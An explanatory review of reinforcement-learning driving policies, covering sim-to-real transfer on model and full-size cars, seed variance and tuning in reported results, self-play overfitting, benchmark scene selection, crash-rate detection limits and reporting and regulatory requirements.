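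The policy's lead over the human driver is more convincing. He had finished fifth in the Polish indoor championship for remote-controlled cars, and his fastest lap was 0.286 s slower than the policy's. On average he was 0.17 s slower, and his off-track error was nine times the policy's. About half of the policy's lead on the fastest lap came from a better line in the middle of the track, and the rest came from carrying more speed through the last corner. However, the conditions favoured the policy. The driver had two hours to practise, watched the car from outside and drove on a floor more slippery than the carpet of a normal race track.

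Without the actuator model, the policy lost 28 times as much time as its average lead over the MPC. On this track, simulator accuracy mattered far more than the choice between learning and conventional control. Czechmanowski and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain a difference of a full second.

### Following a planned path

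An earlier experiment tested what happens when the tyres have much less grip than the policy has met in training. Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *TC-Driver*, compared three drivers in the F1TENTH simulator:

- an end-to-end policy, which receives the car's motion and its position on the track and has to find its own line
- TC-Driver, which also receives 30 points of a planned path ahead and loses reward for straying from it
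- an MPC that assumes the normal friction

Both policies trained with friction values around 1.05, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Average friction in the test was 0.2 lower, a drop of more than five standard deviations. Each driver attempted 21 laps.

| Driver | Crashes | Average completed lap |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end policy | 20 of 21 (95%) | 59.0 s |
| MPC | 8 of 21 (38%) | 46.3 s |
| TC-Driver | 3 of 21 (14%) | 53.5 s |

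The planned path in this experiment came from a lap driven by an MPC, so a conventional planner had already decided where to brake into a bend and where to leave it. TC-Driver only had to keep the car on that path, and the points ahead showed which way the road turned. The end-to-end policy swerved even on straights. On a track of more than 450 m, its lap was 12.7 m longer than the MPC's reference lap, compared with 2.3 m for TC-Driver.

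TC-Driver's lower speed probably helped too. Driving the same line 14% more slowly requires about 25% less sideways acceleration, and the test removed about 19% of the grip. But lower speed can't be the whole explanation, because the end-to-end policy was even slower on the one lap it completed. Ghignone and colleagues don't claim that TC-Driver is better than MPC in general, and they point out that an MPC could learn the new friction while driving.

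The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the planned path from the effect of the reward for staying close to it. The end-to-end policy trained for only a million steps and may have needed more. Czechmanowski and colleagues' policy without a view of the bends ahead raced well after 120 million steps, though it didn't face such a large change in friction.

On three new tracks with normal friction, TC-Driver followed the centreline instead of an optimised path. It completed every lap on two of the tracks. On the third, it crashed in 8 of 21 laps, while the end-to-end policy crashed in 5. The MPC never crashed. Ghignone and colleagues suspect that the third track differed too much in scale from the training track.

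### TC-Driver on a real car

TC-Driver's robustness in simulation didn't carry over to the real F1TENTH car. In *RLPP*, Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had to reduce its speed command to 55% before it could complete a lap. Even then, it didn't manage ten laps in a row, and its slowest lap took 23.5 s.

In their new controller, RLPP, the learned policy only adds a correction to the steering and speed commands of the conventional Pure Pursuit controller. On the real car, they used 55% of this correction, the largest share that allowed ten uninterrupted laps. RLPP averaged 13.60 s per lap, compared with 14.35 s for Pure Pursuit alone and about 12.6 s for an MPC with a tyre model.

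Ghignone and colleagues also ran the controllers in the simulator with the same settings as on the real car. RLPP's simulated lap took 13.89 s, 2.1% longer than its real one. The gap was 4.2% for Pure Pursuit and more than eight times RLPP's for TC-Driver. RLPP's gap was small partly because the controller had been tuned on the real car. The researchers did not train the policy further, but they adjusted how much of it to use until the car stayed on the track.

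### Model accuracy and randomisation together

These experiments suggest that an accurate model and moderate randomisation both help and that neither replaces the other. Czechmanowski and colleagues fitted their model carefully, but some variation in friction still reduced the off-track error. Varying friction also doesn't teach a policy to allow for a steering delay missing from its simulator. RLPP was trained with friction that varied by about 30%, in a simulator whose dynamics Ghignone and colleagues call quite imprecise, and it remained about 8% slower than their MPC.

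The two studies are only roughly comparable because Czechmanowski and colleagues' car received its position from motion capture, while RLPP used the car's own sensors and computer. A direct test would require training policies in both a fitted and an unfitted simulator, each with several levels of randomisation, and racing them all on one track.

Small cars also make it practical to continue training on the real vehicle, because mistakes are much easier to justify than with a two-tonne car. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), a race car trained in simulation overshot its goal because the simulator modelled drifting inaccurately. After 20 practice runs in the real world, the car reached the goal faster and stopped more precisely.

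The racing tests leave out most of what makes road driving difficult. The cars drove alone on known tracks, so the policies didn't have to recognise pedestrians or predict what other drivers would do. A full-size car also differs from a model car in its tyres, steering and delays.

### Full-size cars on a test track

*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a full-size car follows a virtual one. The group, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, trained a policy with a kinematic bicycle model. During the test, the policy controls a virtual car in that same model on the vehicle's computer, and conventional controllers make the real car follow it. The virtual car waits for a step if the real car falls too far behind, and takes two steps at once if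 the real car gets ahead.

The real car drove a closed, paved course of 1.9 km at up to 40 km/h. On average, it was 2.9 cm to the side of the virtual path and 6.8 cm from its intended position along it, and its speed differed by 0.11 m/s. The largest errors, 18.5 cm sideways and 50 cm along the path, occurred as the car set off.

These figures measure the gap that remains while the controllers constantly correct it, so they don't show how well the policy would have driven the car on its own.

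In *MILER*, a later paper from the same group, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) sent the policy's commands directly to a 2.5-tonne vehicle. The vehicle sometimes oscillated and reacted late, and it failed to get round the first bend, driving towards an obstacle and stopping in front of it. When the commands went through the virtual car instead, the same policy drove two different vehicles for a total of 17.3 km without human intervention. The 3 km course included hairpin bends, obstacles and tall grass, and the vehicles mapped their surroundings with cameras and laser scanners. The run ended when the heavier vehicle, in rain and fading light, classified a gap as too narrow and stopped.

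The bicycle model was adequate partly because the vehicles drove gently. Their sideways acceleration never exceeded 2.2 m/s², half the value at which the model becomes misleading on a dry road. Perception contributed to the remaining differences. On a simpler course, the two vehicles' paths were 12 cm apart on average when each used its own sensors and 8 cm apart when both received the same prepared map.

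### A van among other road users

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy trained in CARLA on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy drove a full-size electric Ford van using one front camera, with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a safety driver on board. It outputs a curvature and a desired speed, which a conventional controller converts into steering, throttle and brake for the particular vehicle.

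The road tests compared two policies that differed in their training reward. In both rewards, a vision-language model, which relates images to text, scored how well each scene matched descriptions such as "clear road" and "collision". The second reward added a larger model that examined several images in a row for hazards such as pedestrians. Neither model helps control the van, and during the road tests both ran only to record how they would have scored the driving. Each policy had 20 attempts at each task.

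| Task | Simpler reward | Reward with hazard detection |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 14 | 18 |
| Pass a stationary obstacle | 5 | 16 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with pedestrians | 2 | 15 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 of 20 attempts with the simpler reward and in 4 with the other reward.

These results don't measure the gap between simulator and road, because the tasks were different. In CARLA, the policy with hazard detection succeeded on 57% of routes with the simulator's perfect map and its original commands, but on only 27% with the camera-based view and the new commands. In CARLA towns it hadn't trained in, it succeeded on at most 10% of routes. On the road it completed 82% of its attempts, but these attempts covered short, slow, isolated situations, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights.

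The simulator results also gave little indication of how much the reward would matter on the road. In the simulator version meant for the van, the two policies completed 6 and 8 of 30 drives, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the road, they completed 21 and 49 of 60 attempts. Huang and colleagues tested one trained policy per reward at one site on a single day, so another training run could change the size of this difference.

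## How far a reported result can be trusted

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce a good driver and a poor one, because the seed determines the network's starting weights and which commands the policy tries. A published score comes from one run or the average of a few, so readers need to know how much scores vary between seeds before they can say that one reward, action space or vehicle model is better than another.

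### Chance between training runs

*CaRL* is unusually easy to check because it reports five training runs for most of its CARLA agents, tests each one three times, and gives the standard deviation across runs. With the same reward, commands and simulator, the Roach planner scored 22 ± 14 using the original PPO settings and 33 ± 10 using settings commonly used for Atari video games.

The standard error of a difference between two averages is

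√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. Here it is √(14²/5 + 10²/5), or 7.7 points. The gain of 11 points is therefore only 1.4 standard errors. If both settings were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one comparison in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from about −7 to 29 points.

The table applies the same calculation to other results from *CaRL*. With so few runs, a difference has to exceed about 2.3 to 2.6 standard errors, depending on the case, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

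| Change | Driving scores | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach's PPO settings to Atari settings | 22 ± 14 to 33 ± 10 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Detailed reward to simple reward, each at its better mini-batch size | 34 ± 7 to 38 ± 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Detailed reward, mini-batch of 256 to 1,024 | 34 ± 7 to 2 ± 2 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Simple reward, 10 million to 300 million samples (three runs) | 31 ± 7 to 64 ± 2 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

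The drop from 34 to 2 and the gain from scaling are far too large to be due to chance, but the 4-point advantage of the simple reward could easily be. The Atari settings may well be better for Roach, but five runs don't establish it. Training clearly became faster, since the time per run fell from 32 ± 2 to 22 ± 1 hours.

More runs would settle the question, but they would take about 45 days on one graphics card. A group would need about 20 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 11 points, assuming standard deviations of 14 and 10. Each run takes 32 hours in one setting and 22 in the other.

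Many groups train each policy once. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports no error bars because repeated training would take too much compute, and argues that 1,000 fixed scenarios give stable averages. A large test set reduces the error from the choice of scenarios, but it doesn't show whether another training seed would have produced a different driver. One of the paper's policies takes about 20 hours to train on eight graphics cards, so five runs on the same cards would take about four days.

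### Tuning and the choice of baseline

A group that trains several policies can also choose which one to publish. The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For Roach with its original settings, the best of five runs would average 22 + 1.16 × 14, or about 38 points. Publishing only that run would add more to the score than the Atari settings did, and would match the average score of the simple reward. Trying many reward weights with one run each and keeping the best has the same effect, because the weights that score highest have usually also had a lucky run.

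Tuning one agent more than the other also affects a comparison. The final agent in *CaRL* loses about a quarter of its lead over Roach when Roach gets the Atari settings. *CaRL* reports Roach's score with both the original and the Atari settings. It also mentions preliminary experiments that guided its design, but doesn't say how many there were.

When the original code is missing, a baseline's score depends partly on guesswork. *CaRL* reimplemented Think2Drive, whose code had not been released. The Think2Drive paper also omitted several key settings, so *CaRL* had to infer them or borrow them from Roach. The reimplementation's score of 7 may reflect these guesses as much as the method.

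Think2Drive's own paper reports a driving score of 56.8 on the "official" test routes, without saying which routes these are. *CaRL* checked whether they could be the standard validation routes, where a car meets about 90 staged hazards in a row. Think2Drive handles 84% of hazards on average, and a typical failure multiplies the score by 0.65. If failures are independent and the car completes every route, the expected score is

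100 × (0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6.

The 56.8 therefore almost certainly comes from easier or shorter routes. Roach's developers made a similar mistake when they claimed the best result on the CARLA leaderboard in their conference paper, because they had tested on the leaderboard's routes without its staged hazards. They later corrected the claim.

Even a baseline with public code can end up with a wrong score when one paper copies another's results. PLUTO is a planner that learns from human driving and can refine its output with hand-written rules. In *CaRL*'s own run, PLUTO with this refinement scored 89.7 on Val14 with IDM traffic. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists 76.88 for the same test, a figure taken from an earlier publication. It lists exactly the same number for PLUTO on a harder set of scenarios, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The planner introduced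 in *Vec-QMDP*, which searches through possible futures and doesn't use reinforcement learning, scored 93.2. Its lead over PLUTO is about 16 points using the copied figure, but only 3.5 using the one from *CaRL*.

### Choices that depend on each other

Changing one component at a time shows its effect with everything else at its starting value, but that effect can differ under other settings. For example, Roach's original learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 25 times lower than the one in the Atari hyperparameters. When *CaRL* raised the learning rate and changed its schedule but left everything else alone, Roach's score fell from 22 to 2. With the full set of Atari hyperparameters, including the same high learning rate, Roach scored 33.

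Whether a high learning rate works depends on how often PPO reuses its data. With Roach's settings, PPO makes 960 updates on each batch, compared with 16 with the Atari settings. Many small updates can work, and so can a few large ones, but many large updates push the policy far from the behaviour that produced the data. A group that tested each setting separately would therefore have rejected the high learning rate.

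The reversal in the ranking of the two rewards is an interaction of the same kind. The simple reward was 13 points behind the detailed one at the small mini-batch size and 36 points ahead at the large one, so the interaction is 49 points. With a standard error of √((7² + 11² + 2² + 3²)/5), or 6.0, the interaction is about eight standard errors from zero. The detailed reward's 13-point lead at the small size is only 2.2 standard errors from zero. The evidence that mini-batch size changes the comparison is therefore stronger than the evidence that the detailed reward wins at the small size.

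A factorial design trains an agent for every combination of choices, so it can detect interactions between them. The table estimates the training time this would take in CARLA for three choices with two options each, as in Wang and colleagues' motorway experiment. The estimate assumes 22 hours per run and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

| Design | Runs | Time on one graphics card | Standard error of one choice's effect |
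|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time, five seeds | 20 | 18 days | 6.3 |
| Factorial, two seeds | 16 | 15 days | 5.0 |
| Factorial, five seeds | 40 | 37 days | 3.2 |

The factorial design with two seeds needs fewer runs than changing one thing at a time, and it is more precise because every run contributes to every comparison. Half of the 16 agents have one reward and half have the other, so the effect of the reward comes from comparing eight runs with eight, instead of five with five. However, this effect is averaged over the other choices, and the average means little if the effect changes sign depending on those choices. Measuring how two choices interact takes more data. With two seeds, the standard error of an interaction is 10 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 49 points but not one of 15.

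The machine time needed rises quickly with scale. At a week per run, training 16 agents with 300 million samples each would occupy a machine with eight graphics cards for almost four months. A group could run the factorial design with 10 million samples and scale up only the best combinations, but which combination is best may also change with scale.

### Policies that have only met themselves

A policy can adapt to the habits of the other vehicles, as it does to a vehicle model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, published in May 2026, tested this by placing the same policies in eight kinds of traffic. Its self-play policy with the simple reward had trained only among copies of itself. The table shows, for seven of the eight kinds, the share of the 1,000 difficult scenes that ended in an at-fault collision. SMART is a model trained to imitate recorded drivers, and the aggressive, normal and cautious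 drivers are the reward-conditioned ones.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner (PDM) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 3.1% |

Testing the self-play policy only among its own copies would make it look safer than PDM, because it crashes there only five times, a rate of 0.5%. In IDM traffic, it crashes 40 times, eight times as often. The exact ratio is uncertain because five crashes is a small count, but the increase is too large to come from the choice of scenes.

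PDM's collision rate also roughly doubles in IDM traffic, so that traffic may be more dangerous for everyone, but this leaves most of the policy's eightfold increase unexplained. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* concludes that the policy has overfitted to its training partners. The results in the table support this. The policy does best among assertive drivers, who resemble it, and its worst results with drivers who react come from cautious ones. It may have learned when its copies will go and when they will give way, and a hesitant driver doesn't behave as it expects.

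Part of the 21.2% arises because a manoeuvre that relies on another car braking slightly will end in a crash if that car is replayed. PDM also has its highest collision rate there, but it waits more, so it runs into this problem less often.

The at-fault rule may hide some of the policy's mistakes. A side-on collision between moving vehicles counts against the tested car only if that car was changing lanes. A car that pulls out at a junction and gets hit in the side may count as blameless. In IDM traffic, about 15% of the self-play policy's drives ended without an at-fault collision, a road departure or an arrival. Some of these drives ran out of time, and others may have ended in crashes that didn't count as the tested car's fault.

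*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also trained a policy with a more detailed reward, which had terms for comfort, lane position and speed, and a base collision penalty of 3 points instead of 0.5. The gap between its collision rates among copies of itself and in IDM traffic was even larger than with the simple reward. Longer training didn't reliably help either. Both policies trained for 100 billion steps, or about 300 years of driving by one car. At every point tested, the simple-reward policy rarely crashed among its copies, while its collision rate in IDM traffic was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement.

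A cross-evaluation like the one in *SceneFactory*, but with traffic models instead of vehicle models, would separate the effects more clearly. It would require training a second policy in IDM traffic and testing both policies in both kinds of traffic. The BehaviorBench software already lets users choose what share of the training traffic follows IDM or recordings.

Robustness is hard to judge from standard benchmarks. For example, the agent in *CaRL* scored almost equally well on nuPlan in replayed and IDM traffic, but it had trained with both, so neither test shows how it would handle other kinds of drivers.

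### Rankings that change with the scenes

The choice of scenes can reverse a ranking even when the traffic stays the same. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares its 1,000 difficult scenes with 1,000 scenes drawn at random from the same Waymo recordings. The self-play policy beats PDM in the difficult scenes and loses to it in the random ones, in all eight kinds of traffic. These are the results with IDM traffic:

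| | Difficult: self-play | Difficult: PDM | Random: self-play | Random: PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 80% | 25% | 92% | 68% |
| At-fault collision | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Comfort | 28 | 91 | 26 | 89 |
| Overall score | 46.7 | 24.0 | 58.8 | 63.7 |

In the random scenes, the self-play policy reaches far more goals than PDM and has almost the same collision rate, but its overall score is lower because its successful drives score worse on style. A drive that fails to reach the goal, leaves the road or causes a collision scores zero. A successful drive scores up to one point, based entirely on style: 50% for following the lane's direction, 30% for staying near its centre and 20% for comfort. The self-play policy averages about 0.64 per successful drive and PDM about 0.94.

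The formula could instead give part of the point for any successful drive and make only the rest depend on style. PDM would then lead in the random scenes only if style made up more than about 83% of the point; below that, the self-play policy would lead in both sets. The reversal does occur under the published formula, but it comes from how the benchmark scores smooth driving as well as from the difficulty of the traffic.

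The score used to select the difficult scenes counts crossing paths, near misses and nearby vehicles, and is then halved if the goal requires neither a turn nor a lane change. PDM can't change lanes, so the selection favours scenes where it is at a disadvantage. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to test interaction, but PDM's score of 24 on these scenes is weak evidence of how it would do in ordinary traffic.

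Some rankings are based on very few scenarios. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that a self-play policy surpassed PDM on interPlan, a set of 80 hand-designed nuPlan scenarios, with a score of 42.1 against 41.7. If a single scenario changed from complete failure to a perfect score, the average would rise by 1.25 points, about three times the difference between the two.

### Traffic that learned from people

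*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests planners among more lifelike drivers by replacing nuPlan's IDM drivers with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible trajectories. At every step, the software ranks the surrounding vehicles by their distance, speed and heading relative to the tested car. The diffusion model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with that car, and the rest follow their recorded trajectories.

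Peng and colleagues checked the realism of this traffic on Test14-Hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. The learned drivers' distribution of times to collision was much closer to that of the recordings than the IDM drivers' was. The learned drivers also nudged around obstacles and changed lanes, which IDM drivers don't do. But 4.8% of them left the drivable area, while no IDM drivers did. The rate in the recordings is 4.4%, so much of the learned drivers' rate may come from the map or the way the software measures departures.

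The new traffic changed the planners' ranking. Two of the planners in the table, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, learned by imitating human drivers. The pass rate is the share of scenes in which a planner scored above 0.5 on every main measure.

| Planner | Score, IDM traffic | Score, learned traffic | Pass rate, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 75.2 | 67.3 | 47% |
| IDM | 62.3 | 57.5 | 43% |
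| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 65% |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 | 67% |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 | 79% |

PDM ranks first of the four planners in IDM traffic and third in learned traffic. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that rule-based planners benefit from simplified traffic and that their own benchmark is fairer. The first claim is plausible because PDM chooses among variants of IDM driving.

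It is less clear whether the new benchmark is fairer. If the traffic model and the imitation planners learned from similar recordings, they may behave alike, just as PDM behaves like IDM. The last row of the table gives some evidence of this. A replayed human drive can't respond to anything, yet it scores 17 points higher in the new traffic, so the surrounding vehicles must be staying closer to what they did in the original recording. A planner that imitates people would then face situations more like those it was trained on.

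The choice of scenes also works against PDM. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that Test14-Hard was built from the scenes of each type in which PDM had done worst. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM stayed ahead of all the imitation planners in the learned traffic, with 90.6 points against 88.5 for Diffusion Planner. One imitation planner, RasterModel, lost points on both sets, so learning from people doesn't guarantee an advantage.

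The smaller gaps between planners' scores on Test14-Hard are uncertain. The benchmark has 272 scenes, and about a fifth of PDM's drives in learned traffic scored zero. Those zeros alone imply a standard deviation of at least 33 points between scenes, which gives the average a standard error of about 2 points. Diffusion Planner's lead of 2.3 points over PlanTF is about the size of that standard error.

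Peng and colleagues did not test any planners trained by reinforcement learning. Their results show that tests in IDM traffic can be misleading, but they do not show whether agents such as those in *CaRL* would perform better or worse among more realistic drivers.

### How rare a crash a benchmark can detect

Suppose a planner completes all 1,118 scenarios of Val14 without a crash. Each lasts 15 s, so the whole test covers 16,770 s, or 4.66 hours. If crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

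λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 3.0 / 4.66 ≈ 0.64 crashes per hour.

A perfect result on Val14 can't rule out one crash every 1.6 hours, or one every 47 km at an assumed average speed of 30 km/h.

The table gives the amount of crash-free testing needed to show, at the same confidence, that a planner is at least as safe as the teenage drivers in Knox and colleagues' comparison.

| Benchmark | Distance per collision | Crash-free distance needed | Scenarios of 15 s at 30 km/h |
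|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk teenager | 2,000 km | 6,000 km | 48,000 |
| Sober teenager | 75,000 km | 225,000 km | 1.8 million |

Simulators can run that many scenarios, but recordings of that many different situations are harder to obtain. Repeating a scenario adds no information if the planner always reacts in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the test scenes are a fair sample of the driving being assessed. Val14 is a selection of scenario types, and its result applies only to the simulator's traffic and vehicle models.

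Current planners are still far from perfect. The agent in *CaRL* scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions in replayed traffic, so at least 29 of its scenes must have included one. That is about one collision every ten minutes. Jin and colleagues' planner scored 99.4, or about one every 40 minutes.

The simulator also can't measure very low collision rates. Recorded human drives score 98.8 on the same measure, so at least 13 of them contain an at-fault collision. These collisions presumably never happened on the road and probably come from the controller's tracking errors. Because the simulator produces a false collision about every 20 minutes, running more scenes can't show that a planner crashes only once in a thousand hours. A researcher would first have to inspect the crashes and separate the planner's errors from the simulator's.

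### What a report has to contain

A published collision rate is meaningful only if the reader knows the task that produced it, and most of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined left out part of the task description. The table lists what a reader needs to know about the task and what can go wrong without it.

| Information | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The full reward, with signs, weights and conditions for ending an episode | A reversed sign can turn a penalty into a bonus |
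| The commands and their limits | A jerk limit or weak brakes can make a crash unavoidable |
| The time step and discount factor | Together they determine how far ahead the agent looks |
| The vehicle model and its parameters, in training and in the test | A policy can exploit a car that no road vehicle resembles |
| The other traffic, in training and in the test | A policy may be safe only among drivers it knows |
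| What the policy observes | The input may reveal the answer |
| The number of seeds and the spread of the results | A small gain may be luck |
| How many settings the researchers tried, for their own method and for the baselines | The best of many attempts looks better than it is |
| A cross-evaluation under another vehicle model or traffic model | It shows how far the result depends on the simulator |

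An agent's success rate can also depend on what it observes. The Waymo recordings don't include the route that a planner should follow, so several groups have used the human driver's path instead. *CaRL* warns that this can reveal a good trajectory to the agent, and cites V-Max, whose agents receive a detailed version of that path, as a case where steering becomes trivial. The high success rates that Charraut and colleagues report for V-Max may partly reflect this help, although their comparison between rewards is less affected because all of their agents received it.

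*CaRL* meets most of these requirements. It lists the PPO settings for each agent side by side and states the limits of the commands in nuPlan, where acceleration ranges from −3.2 to 2.4 m/s² and the steering angle extends to 0.84 rad (48°) on either side. At the braking limit, the car needs about 30 m to stop from 50 km/h, which matters when interpreting its collisions. However, the paper does not report how much its nuPlan scores vary between training runs.

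By contrast, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tests its planners in eight kinds of traffic, more than any other study here, but trains each policy only once. It publishes every reward weight, but gives the number of adjustable settings in its reward-conditioned policy as ten in some places and nine in another. Readers can resolve such slips by checking the released code, so publishing code is worthwhile even when a paper seems complete.

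### What regulators ask for

Regulators approve a finished vehicle, so they ask for different evidence. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers type approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation as supporting evidence. The version adopted in 2022 requires them to show that the simulation is credible for this purpose, which includes comparing it with physical tests and describing its limits and uncertainties. UN guidelines on validating automated driving take a similar approach, and the UN's forum for vehicle regulations later set out to write binding rules. Both sets of requirements may have changed since 2022.

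The vehicle model is the main overlap with the list above. A research paper can describe its bicycle model completely without giving evidence that a particular car behaves that way. Most of the simulation experiments would lack this evidence. *SceneFactory*, for example, fitted its more detailed vehicle model to another simulated car rather than a real one.

Random seeds and tuning matter less for approving a vehicle, because the manufacturer installs one fixed policy and the tests apply to that policy, however lucky its training was. They matter again when the manufacturer retrains it, because the new policy may drive differently even with the same reward, commands and simulator. The old test results don't show that the new policy is safe.
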